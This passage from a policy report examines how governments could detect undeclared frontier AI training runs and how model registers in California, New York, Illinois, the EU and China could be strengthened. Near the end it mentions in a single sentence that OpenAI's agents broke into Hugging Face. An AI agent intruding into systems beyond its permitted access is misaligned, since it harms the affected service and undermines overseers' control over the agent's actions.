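Companies might also stop releasing their best models. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 researchers gave clear views on what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep such models internal, and only a fifth expected public release. One interviewee predicted that companies would train a large model, keep it private because it was uneconomical to run and easy for rivals to copy, and sell cheaper models trained on its answers.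 The public would then keep getting new products, but the private model's lead over them could last indefinitely.

All of these estimates rest on models that their developers eventually acknowledged. If no company has mentioned a model and no outsider has tested it, the first evidence of it may have to come from the chips, buildings and electricity used to train it.

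## Detecting a training run that nobody has announced

A government trying to find a concealed model has to look for the chips, buildings, electricity, money and staff that training requires, because it can't question the model or read about its results. With current methods, officials could probably find a site that was training a model at New York's threshold of 10^26 operations, unless the developer had disguised the site, but they would probably miss one at the European threshold of 10^25.

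### How large a secret training run would be

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations per second in a 16-bit number format. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a developer might get 40% of that in practice. Training with 10^26 operations in 100 days, or 8.64 × 10^6 seconds, would then take

10^26 / (10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000 chips.

Including its share of the servers and network, each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so the computers need about 40 megawatts (MW). Cooling and other overheads add 20% to 50%. The costs in the table use Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power. The last row uses the earlier calculation for DeepSeek's V3.

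| Training compute | H100s for 100 days | Power | Cost to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP (New York's threshold) | 29,000 | 40 MW | $1.5 billion |
| 10^25 FLOP (European threshold) | 2,900 | 4 MW | $150 million |
| 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (DeepSeek's V3) | 960 | 1.3 MW | $50 million |

These figures depend on the assumptions. A developer willing to wait 300 days needs only a third of the chips. As far as Epoch AI knows, most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers (*Methodology*), which an H100 processes twice as fast. That could halve the reduced footprint.

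The developer might not need a new site. According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.475 million H100s. At the same 40% efficiency, 2% of Colossus 2 could do 10^26 operations in 100 days, and the whole site could do them in two days. A government therefore has to find out what companies are doing at known sites as well as search for unreported ones.

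### The early proposals

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a system with three parts. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights. Developers would keep enough information about each training run to prove to an inspector how they had produced those weights. Governments would also monitor chip sales, so that nobody could collect a large number of untracked chips.

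*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) surveys the options, including some that don't depend on special chips, such as satellite images, energy monitoring and whistleblowers. As a precedent for energy monitoring, it cites economists' use of energy data to check official economic figures.

Much of this thinking comes from arms control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how states use satellites to look for secret weapons facilities, radar to detect missile tests, and a worldwide network of acoustic and air-particle sensors to detect nuclear explosions. Training a model produces no such distinctive signal outside the data center, and from a distance it looks much like running a chatbot.

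Researchers have more recently studied the size at which each method stops working. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared the policies in eight proposals for international agreements. They concluded that monitoring known chips remains feasible even when the amount of computing that matters is small, but that finding hidden chips becomes much harder.

### Satellite images

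Epoch AI's researchers find data centres through news reports, company statements, building permits and satellite images. In the images they look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. They estimate the site's power from the type of cooling equipment and the number and size of its fans. For a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, they estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit document.

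Most estimates are less precise. Epoch expects its figure for a site's computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true one about 80% of the time. For a site estimated at 40 MW, that is a range of about 29 to 56 MW, or roughly 0.7 to 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. The estimate would show that the site deserved attention, but not whether it could exceed New York's threshold in that time.

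As of November 6, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%. A year earlier, according to Epoch's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, it covered about 15%. The database now has 99 sites with a total of 15.7 gigawatts of computing power.

Epoch generally starts with the largest sites, most of them American and many publicly announced, so the 45% isn't the probability of finding a secret site. Much of the other 55% is probably in ordinary data centres that Epoch hasn't studied yet. A 40 MW site would be smaller than nearly everything on the list, and Epoch acknowledges that many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing.

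Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres only above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s. They rely on a test of an image-recognition program by Joshua Clymer, which found every data centre in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below it. The sample was very small, and they caution that intelligence agencies may do better.

A limit in this range makes physical sense because large cooling towers are economical only above 5 to 10 MW and look out of place on a small building. A 1 MW data centre can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket. The 40 MW site from the table is therefore well above the limit, and the 4 MW site is below it.

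Deliberate concealment makes detection less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out hidden sites with the capacity of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, a range that includes the 29,000 needed for 10^26 operations. Some buildings are hard to recognise even when nobody is trying to hide them. A standard Amazon data centre, for example, can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling fans outside.

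### Electricity use

Utility records offer another way to find a site. Most commercial buildings use less electricity at night, while a data centre's consumption stays high and fairly constant. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines show the same pattern, however. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official count of 137 American mining sites with a combined capacity of over 10,000 MW, an average of 75 MW each. A 40 MW load would appear in the records, but officials would still have to find out what it was for.

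A 4 MW load would leave officials with many more candidates. A 2023 estimate puts the number of data centres worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 MW and at 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Officials also need the utility's cooperation, which a foreign government running a secret project would not offer.

Power consumption can help reveal training at a site officials already know about. When thousands of chips train a model together, they usually calculate at the same time and then exchange results, so their power consumption rises and falls in step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested whether a meter taking at least two readings a second could distinguish this pattern from a declared inference workload (the everyday running of finished models). The method detected training in at least three quarters of five-minute windows against most of the concealment strategies in the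 study.

A day has 288 such windows, which seems to make detection nearly certain. Even if a better strategy reduced the rate to 1% per window, the chance of at least one detection in a day would be

1 − 0.99^288 ≈ 94%.

This calculation assumes that the windows are independent, but a strategy that works in one window will probably work in the next. By the same arithmetic, if the meter wrongly flagged 1% of windows at an honest company's site that only ran chatbots, it would raise a false alarm on 94% of days. An inspector would need to see many flagged windows before acting, and even then might be wrong, because the study found that the method misclassifies some other workloads as training.

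### Chip sales and locations

Governments could track new chips from the factory, because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML supplies the most advanced lithography machines.

Chips that are already in use are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to specific companies. They think researchers could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for more than 30 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations each, though these chips are probably scattered among many owners.

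Sales records show only the first buyer of the chips, who may resell them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Less than 5% of the central estimate would be enough for a training run of 10^26 operations.

That interval is wide because so little is known about the detection rate. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch assumed that these sources had detected between 10% and 80% of the chips diverted from legal sales, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Before any correction for false allegations, the total would be 375,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 3 million at 10%. Epoch narrowed the range with a separate estimate of how many chips dealers sell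 inside China.

The AI Futures Project is more optimistic about what a determined search could achieve. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the group's scenario in which the United States and China jointly regulate AI, and estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% of Epoch's 20.2 million would still be about 300,000 chips, ten times as many as the run in the table needs.

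The group also estimated, with 80% confidence, that a secret Chinese project started a year before such an agreement could acquire 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This figure comes from a quotation in a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*. The post says that team members had different intuitions and remain very uncertain. Both estimates also assume cooperation or enforcement that doesn't exist today, so they probably make detection look easier than it would be now.

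### Reports from cloud providers

A developer can rent chips instead of buying them. The run in the table takes about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost $140 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. A cloud provider would notice a customer spending that much and could report it to the government.

Chip records also omit rented computing. Epoch AI excludes it from its smuggling estimate because American export controls generally allow Chinese customers to use chips located in other countries, with some restrictions. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party describes China as dependent on foreign cloud computing. A government that counted only the chips inside China would therefore underestimate what Chinese developers could train.

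BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that enforces the export controls, has published warning signs and recommended checks for companies in response to schemes for diverting chips. It notes that the controls also address access to advanced chips through data centres. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only two include identity checks on cloud customers, while five include some form of reporting on how owners use their computing capacity.

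Such reports would produce many false leads, since a company serving a popular chatbot may rent as many chips as one training a new model. They could also miss a developer that split the work among several providers, unless officials knew which accounts belonged to the same customer. Developers with their own data centres wouldn't appear in the reports.

### Inspections

Shavit's snapshots would let inspectors check a known site without watching every chip. Suppose a site has a million chips, about the size of OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, and its operator secretly uses 29,000 of them to train a model. An inspector who examines snapshots from 100 randomly chosen chips has a

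1 − 0.971^100 ≈ 95%

chance of finding at least one from the secret project. For a run a tenth of the size the chance falls to 25%, and she would need to sample about 1,000 chips to get back to 95%. She would then compare the snapshots with the operator's records to see whether they belonged to a declared model.

The calculation works only if she chooses from all the chips and the snapshots are genuine. According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, American prosecutors allege that a group accused of smuggling servers to China set up dummy servers in US warehouses before customs inspections. Inspectors could have counted the right number of machines and wrongly concluded that the real servers were still there.

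Chip counts can also reveal that hardware is unaccounted for. The Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch treats the missing 50,000 as uncertain evidence of smuggling. Someone looking for a secret training run would also have good reason to ask about them.

### Staff and whistleblowers

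Employees can describe the model, which satellite images cannot show, but each employee may know only part of the project. A technician could report an undeclared building full of chips without knowing what they were for, and a researcher could describe the model without knowing where the chips were.

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a forum post, points out that leaks become more likely as a development becomes more important and more people know about it. If each of *n* people independently has a probability *q* of talking within a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. With *q* at 0.5%, that chance is 63% for 200 people and less than 10% for 20. Nobody knows the value of *q*, but it is probably lower for a military project that selects its staff for loyalty and punishes leaks.

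Legal protection might make insiders more likely to report a secret training run. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes protections for whistleblowers and cites Recital 172 of the EU's AI Act, which extends existing European protections to people who report infringements of the Act. Such protections wouldn't help someone whose own government was running the project, unless that person could leave the country.

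Reports from staff can be mistaken or malicious, so officials need a way to check them. If a technician describes a building, a satellite image may be enough to confirm that it exists, even if the image would never have attracted attention by itself.

### Why computing capacity doesn't identify a model

A government can find a large data centre without knowing whether anyone is training a model there. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has computing capacity equivalent to about 81,000 H100s and 170 MW of power for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. By the same calculation as before, it could carry out 10^26 operations in 36 days. In August 2026, Epoch AI concluded that one building was operating, partly because moving fans had left coloured traces in a satellite image. The traces don't show whether the chips were training one large model, training twenty small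 ones or answering customers' questions.

Epoch often doesn't know who uses a site either, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent capacity under agreements that are often secret. A site's capacity therefore gives an upper limit on what somebody could have trained there, but doesn't show which models they trained, which the register has to record.

Linking chips to a particular model is hard even when everyone can use the model. DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026, and Reuters later reported that the company had used Huawei's Ascend chips for some of the training. Cunningham notes in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* that Huawei didn't say in its own announcement which stage of training had used them. Pre-training usually takes far more computing than the later stages, so the stage matters to anyone trying to infer from chips which models were trained.

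Compute is also becoming a weaker sign of capability as training methods improve. If the computing needed for a given capability fell by two thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations now would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, and the power needed to train it would fall from 40 MW to about 4.5 MW. A satellite search that could find the training run today would probably miss it then, though the model would be just as capable.

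More efficient chips have a similar effect. Epoch's figures work out at about 0.84 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at Colossus 2 in the United States, compared with 2.1 at Horinger in China. The same 10^26 run would therefore need about 25 MW at Colossus 2 and 61 MW at Horinger. A government that counted only megawatts would overestimate Horinger's computing capacity relative to that of Colossus 2.

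Developers can also divide training between sites, usually with some loss of efficiency. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart give this as a reason to track chips instead of data centres. They estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW. Six sites of that size could together do the work of the 40 MW site, but each would be below the 10 MW limit for satellite detection.

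### What it means to find nothing

A search that finds nothing should make a secret training run seem less likely, but how much less depends on how good the search was. If *p* is the probability of a secret run before the search and *d* is the chance that the search would have found it, the probability afterwards is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

If the prior probability of a secret run is 10%, 100 of 1,000 such situations involve one. A search that detects 80% of secret runs misses 20, so it finds nothing in 920 situations, of which 20, or about 2%, still involve a secret run. A search that detects only 30% misses 70 and finds nothing in 970 situations, which leaves a probability of about 7%, not much below the original 10%.

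| Prior probability | After a search that catches 30% | After a search that catches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 7% | 2% |
| 50% | 41% | 17% |

Two people with different priors can therefore agree on how good a search was and still disagree about its result. Someone who initially put the probability of an unannounced training run at 50% has good reason to keep looking after a search that would satisfy someone who put it at 1%.

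A second search helps only if it can find runs that the first one missed. Two independent searches that each catch 30% of secret runs together catch 51%, and if both find nothing, a 10% prior probability of a secret run falls to about 5%. If both rely on spotting cooling towers, the second will miss the same small sites, and the probability will stay close to the 7% that remained after the first search. Searching satellite images and then interviewing staff is therefore more informative than searching the same images twice.

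Finding nothing is also weaker evidence against a small run than against a large one. Suppose a government gives a 5% probability to a secret 40 MW run and another 5% to a secret 4 MW run, and its search would catch 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second. If the search finds nothing, the government should lower the probability of the large run to about 0.5% and that of the small run to about 4.7%. The total falls by almost half, but nearly all of the remaining probability is for the small run, which the search would probably have missed.

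These detection rates are all illustrative, because nobody has measured how often a real search finds a secret training run. Clymer's test comes closest, but it used data centres that were already known.

### Claims about secret state models

Governments have the money to train a frontier model in secret. OECD's *US Approves $9 Billion for AI Chips Amid National Security Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press coverage, reported in May that the US government had approved a secret $9 billion package to help agencies such as the NSA and CIA acquire AI chips and infrastructure. At Epoch's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about 240 MW, six times what the 10^26 run needs.

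The report is evidence of the agencies' plans for chips, but it doesn't mention a secret model. It says a chip shortage had forced the agencies to rely on Anthropic's models, even though the government had blacklisted those models as a national security threat. An agency with an equally good model of its own would have had less reason to rely on Anthropic's. The agencies could also use the new chips to run commercial models on secret networks.

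The United States could also train a model in existing commercial data centres. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* calculates that pooling the country's computing resources under one organisation could by itself bring forward the growth of training runs by about a year. A project on that scale would be hard to keep secret because the data centres' customers would notice the missing capacity, though they might not notice the loss of 2% of one large site.

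There is evidence that Chinese institutions linked to the military have bought restricted chips. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found restricted Nvidia chips in multimillion-dollar contracts, mostly with buyers tied to the government and the defence industry. It also identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. At $25,000 per H100, roughly the price in some of Epoch's smuggling cases, that would buy about 540 chips, less than 2% of the 29,000. Other shipments may have escaped notice, but these purchases alone couldn't support a secret frontier model.

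Claims about particular sites are supported by less evidence. *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* speculates that a huge military complex could conceal a project to build AGI (AI with general human-level abilities). It acknowledges that a preliminary, non-specialist review found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, and adds that a secret project would try to hide any evidence.

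That is a fair reason to give the review little weight. If it would have caught 30% of such projects, finding nothing should lower a reader's estimate that one exists from 10% to about 7%. But the missing evidence can't support the claim, because a search is at least as likely to find nothing when there is no project as when there is a well-hidden one.

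## Which changes would close which gap

Most of the gaps in today's registers come from choices that legislators could make differently. The table compares these choices for the main regimes. California has no register, but its law requires reports that could supply the information for one. The last row covers a bill that Congress hasn't passed.

| Regime | Trigger | Unit of entry | Public content | Internal use | Penalty |
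|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's filing | Offering certain services to the public | Service, often a whole model family | Name, number, date, company, province | Exempt | Usually an order to stop or correct |
| EU notification | 10^25 FLOP, or designation | Model | A list, not yet public | Disputed | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| New York, from 2027 | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Developer | Names of developers that filed | Confidential summaries every three months | $1,000 a day without a statement |
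| Illinois, from 2027 | Same as New York | Developer | Audit summaries, from 2028 | Same as California | $1,000 a day without a statement |
| California | Same as New York | No register | Safety frameworks and model reports | Confidential summaries every three months | Up to $1 million per violation |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10^26 FLOP, $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending | Developer | Names of developers | Reports on catastrophic risk | Up to $1 million per violation per day |

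Illinois will have the second American register. From January 1, 2027, a large developer must have a disclosure statement on file to operate a frontier model there, and must renew it every year, according to METR (2026). If the statement resembles New York's, it won't name any models.

### A new entry for each substantial version

To close the detail gap, a register has to give a model a separate entry once it has changed enough. That threshold is hard to define, but California's AB 2013 contains one possible test. The law, which requires summaries of training data, covers any new version or update that "materially changes functionality or performance", including through retraining or fine-tuning, according to Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect*.

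California's frontier law, SB 53, instead leaves this to the developer's own safety framework, as New York's law does (Inside Global Tech, *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation*). The European code similarly lets providers decide what counts as a material change to their safety justification, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*.

A regulator could take over this decision by publishing a list of changes that count. The list could start with the 20% margin in size, compute or data that McKernon and colleagues suggested, but a company can now improve a model a great deal with relatively little extra training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that nearly every major frontier regulation assumes that progress comes from ever larger pre-training runs, and that recent events have undermined this assumption. The list should therefore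 also include a large rise in test scores and the removal of a safeguard. For any other change to the weights, a single line with the date and the version replaced would be enough.

Suppose a developer changes its models 30 times a year and three of the changes are substantial. If a full entry takes 40 hours of staff time and a single line takes one, the year's work is

3 × 40 + 27 × 1 = 147 hours,

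compared with 1,200 hours for 30 full entries. The hours are guesses, but a company with $500 million in revenue could afford either.

Internal models are harder to divide into versions, because a company can fine-tune a model continuously when no customers depend on it. Recording a new version on a fixed schedule would help. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* suggests reporting benchmark scores at every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner, and the register could use the same schedule.

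New York might be able to make this change sooner than California. New York's regulators can write rules directly, whereas California relies on recommendations to the legislature to update definitions, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

### Reporting a model before its release

Requiring companies to report models earlier would do most to close the scope gap for unreleased models. California's law, like New York's, already treats a company as a frontier developer once it has "initiated the training" of a large enough model, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes. But neither law requires the company to tell the state about that model when training starts.

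A short amendment could require developers to report a training run two weeks before it begins, with a working name, the planned compute and the expected end date. A company that planned a smaller run and then decided to extend it would have to report the extension before crossing the threshold, which would make it harder to use a change of plan as an excuse for reporting late.

McKernon and colleagues worried that early registration would flood the authorities with experimental models. This seems unlikely at a threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI projected about 30 models above that level by the start of 2027. Even if developers had abandoned three runs of the same size for each of these models, the authorities would receive only about 120 reports over several years.

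Internal deployment needs its own reporting trigger, because a report about a planned training run doesn't show whether anybody uses the resulting model. The laws in California and New York refer to models that a company uses "extensively" internally, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that neither defines the word. A regulator could define it as use by more than 50 employees for more than 30 days, or any use in developing another model. Without the second condition, a team of ten could use an unregistered model to build the company's next one.

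Some legislatures may not need to amend their laws. *AI Behind Closed Doors* found that "deploy" could in most cases cover more than public or commercial release, so official guidance might be enough.

An early trigger would also help with a problem that *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* calls circular. Regulators need information to oversee internal systems but can get it only through oversight. For example, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, would let officials request a company's code, data and weights, but they would already have to know which company to ask.

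California may be moving in this direction. In November 2026 its Government Operations Agency, advised by four experts, recommended independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could hardly enforce this without knowing which models were in training. One of the experts, Gillian Hadfield, co-wrote the 2023 and 2024 proposals for national registers. The agency also recommended requiring developers to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The recommendations have no legal force, but legislators can introduce bills from December 7.

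After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company asked California to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation (Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It accepts that the law should apply to these models before release, but it didn't ask for a requirement to report them.

Trade associations have been less willing. While California was considering SB 53, Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association called the bill burdensome and its reporting mandates vague, in a statement published by Kiowa County Press. His complaint about vagueness is a reason to choose a precise trigger. The federal government has also actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. A new state duty might therefore lead to a dispute in court or Congress even if the companies accepted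 it.

### Duties on the company as a whole

A developer can stay below a compute threshold and still build a strong model. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes regulating the company instead of the model, because a frontier model is soon out of date but the company that made it will probably still exist.

New York and Illinois already register companies, but that is insufficient when companies don't have to list their models, as in New York. A better law would use company size to decide who must report, and require those companies to list every model they train or use above a much lower compute limit, such as 10^24 FLOP. A large developer that stopped a training run at 9 × 10^25 FLOP would still have to list the model. DeepSeek would also have to list V3, which used about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, if the company met the size test.

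The main dispute would be over the size test. New York's test and the FRONTIER Act's both exempt a laboratory that has spent billions of dollars but has no revenue, whereas a test based only on spending would include it. In a related approach, a proposed California ballot initiative would have created a commission to regulate companies that do substantial AI research and development in the state and reach a certain scale (California Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026).

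*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, argues that which companies to cover is also one of the early choices that will shape California's approach for years.

A spending test would exempt small firms. A company that adapts an open model for dentists spends far less than $1 billion on AI, so it would have nothing to report. The test would also exempt a small team that trains an unusually good model cheaply, which is harder to justify. A reasonable compromise would be a free one-page form for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Training with that much compute costs about $14 million at the price assumed earlier for rented chips, so the form would be a small burden for any firm that had to file it.

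### A public index with a confidential record behind it

Leaks would harm developers more if they had to report earlier, because a rival that learned of a new pre-training run would know about the model months before its release. Developers also treat how they select and clean their training data as a trade secret, and they have raised concerns that detailed disclosure would let competitors copy their methods, according to Mondaq.

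The register can reduce this risk by showing different information to different people.

| Information | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, planned compute, expected end of training | Regulator | Two weeks before training |
| Internal tasks, number of staff with access, safeguards | Regulator | When internal use begins |
| Model number, developer, who has access, parent model | Everyone | At first outside access, or six months after internal use begins |
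| Weights, code and security arrangements | Inspectors, on the company's premises | During an inspection |

Existing practice supports much of this. California exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk from its public records law, according to the bill text reproduced by the law firm Sidley. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* recommends first telling regulators which family a model belongs to, then publishing this after a short delay. The six-month limit in the table is for models such as GPT-6.1 Astra, which would otherwise never appear in the index because nobody outside the developer received access.

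A database of every frontier model in training would attract foreign intelligence services as well as competitors. The best protection is to leave out whatever a thief could use. The register doesn't need weights, code or training data. It also shouldn't include who holds a model's weights and how they protect them, which developers had to report under a 2023 federal requirement. Inspectors can examine those arrangements on site. According to METR, Illinois already lets developers require its auditors to work on the developers' premises and accept limits on copying.

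The regulator could also store training compute as a range, such as 1 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP. A thief would still learn which companies were training large models and roughly when they would finish. Competitors might pay for that information, so the risk of a leak remains a drawback of early reporting.

Another objection is that nobody will read the entries. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that quarterly risk summaries could become a formality, because large developers must send them even when nothing has changed. Register entries are less likely to become one if companies update them only when the model, its uses or access to it changes. Companies would confirm each entry twice a year, as McKernon and colleagues proposed, instead of writing a new summary each quarter.

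Someone still has to analyse the entries. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends at least $84 million a year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would pay for much more than analysing a register. Ten analysts at an assumed $200,000 each would cost $2 million, about a fifth of what New York has budgeted to implement its whole Act. The public index would also attract unpaid readers. Trivium and Qian learned much about China's register from its published entries, including things the official totals don't show.

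### One number for the same model everywhere

The US Food and Drug Administration keeps a database that lists each medical device's unique identifier, name, model and version. McKernon and colleagues say its purpose is to track devices precisely throughout their life. AI models have no equivalent, so a researcher comparing two registers has to guess whether similar names refer to the same model.

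Suppose California gave a model the number CA-2027-014-03, where 03 meant the third substantial version. Its developer would use the same number in New York and Brussels. The entry for an adapted model would list both its own number and its parent's. The entry for Mercedes-Benz's voice assistant in China, for example, could point to its parent, Skylark.

The developer could also supply a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. Identical copies of the weights have the same hash, and changing even one number changes the hash. An inspector could therefore check, without taking a copy, that the model on a company's servers was the registered version. The hash wouldn't match a compressed or fine-tuned copy, so the link to the parent model would still be necessary.

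Shared numbers would close the part of the detail gap that comes from inconsistent names, and would make estimates of the compliance gap more reliable. In the capture-recapture example, failing to match five models raised the estimated total from 80 to 100. Shared numbers would not help find a model that nobody has registered anywhere.

The technical work would be small, but getting governments to agree would be difficult. McKernon and colleagues wanted national registers that follow common international standards. California, New York and Illinois could start without waiting for such standards, because their laws use the same compute and revenue thresholds. CSIS lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

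China already issues its own filing numbers and may see little benefit in replacing them. Publishing a table that matches those numbers to foreign ones would work nearly as well as replacing them, and outside researchers could maintain it. Governments could share the numbers without sharing the confidential records, which should make some more willing to take part.

### Checks by app stores, cloud providers and public buyers

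Officials searching alone will miss many unregistered models, so several proposals give part of the work to companies that already deal with developers. McKernon and colleagues wanted checks by business customers to be the main method of enforcement, ahead of fines.

An app store can require a registration number before accepting an app, as Huawei's does in China, and a public buyer can require one in its tenders. Both checks would help close the compliance gap for products on sale, but not for models that developers keep in-house.

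A cloud provider could intervene before a model exists by asking for a registration number when a customer rents more than 7 million chip-hours over 100 days. That is a tenth of what the training run of 10^26 operations described earlier needed. Customers who offer a chatbot would also reach that level, and would give the number of the model they run. Like reports from cloud providers, this check would miss developers with their own data centres.

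The checker also has to confirm that the number belongs to the customer, since anyone could copy one from the index. Comparing company names would catch the most obvious copying. A firm that legitimately resells another company's model would have to show its contract or, under the Chinese rules, its own registration.

The burden on small firms depends on who does the checking. A bakery that uses a chatbot to answer emails shouldn't have to consult a government database. If large app stores, cloud companies and government departments have to check the register, a small app developer only has to enter a registration number once. The large platforms would probably object to becoming enforcers, particularly if they were liable for mistakes.

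The main danger is that registration turns into a licence. If an app store refuses products without a registration number and the authority takes five months to issue one, the developer can't sell through that store for that long. The authority should therefore issue the number automatically when it receives a complete form, and examine the contents afterwards.

### Audits and larger penalties

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, and that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Publishing more information can't entirely solve this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that many important details take expertise to interpret and should often stay confidential, so independent auditors should examine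 them and publish their conclusions.

Illinois will require such audits every year from 2028. Auditors will check whether a developer has followed the required procedures, including its own framework, but will not assess whether its models are safe (METR). This is a serious limit for safety, but it matters less for a register, where the main question is whether the company has reported everything.

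The auditor's starting point affects which missing entries she can find. If she starts with the company's list of models, she can check only whether those models are in the register. She can also find models the company left off its list if she starts with the records of its computing clusters and traces each of the largest jobs to a register entry. California or Illinois could write this test into its audit standards.

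Developers usually choose and pay their own auditors. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind the state's new auditor laws, has pointed out this conflict of interest, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that they will be hired again (CalMatters). Illinois forbids auditors to have a financial interest in the developer or to accept payment that depends on the findings, but auditors may still hope to be rehired.

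California's November recommendations go further. The state would license auditors and consider assigning them to companies itself. Auditors would give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. These audits would cost developers more than any other change described here, so it makes sense to require them only of the largest developers.

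Larger penalties work only if the company thinks it might be caught. Suppose a company with $50 billion in revenue has a 20% chance of being caught after staying off a register for a year. The expected cost is the chance of detection times the penalty:

New York: 0.2 × $365,000 = $73,000

EU maximum: 0.2 × 3% × $50 billion = $300 million

Keeping a new model secret for a year could easily be worth more than $73,000. Even if detection were certain, the expected fine in New York would rise only to $365,000, so the state needs larger penalties more than better detection. The EU instead needs better ways to find models that nobody has reported. Its maximum fine is already high enough to deter almost anyone, though actual fines may be much lower.

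Large fines would be unfair to companies that misunderstood the rules, like the Chinese firm that thought its supplier's filing covered its own product. Setting fines as a percentage of revenue would at least adjust them to the company's size. The authority could also waive the fine for any company that registers late but before officials contact it, which would give companies a reason to correct their mistakes.

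Proposals that require only reporting may meet less resistance than those that require audits. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

### One model under both sets of rules

Suppose a Californian company with $2 billion in revenue starts training a model called Heron on March 1, 2027. The run will take 100 days and 2 × 10^26 operations. The company already has an older frontier model, so it has disclosure statements on file in New York and Illinois. It has signed the European code and plans to sell Heron in Europe, but not in China.

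The table compares the laws that will apply in 2027 with what those laws would be if California, New York, Illinois and the EU all adopted the changes described above.

| Date | Event | Rules already enacted | Changed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 15, 2027 | Two weeks before training | No report due | All four authorities receive a confidential record |
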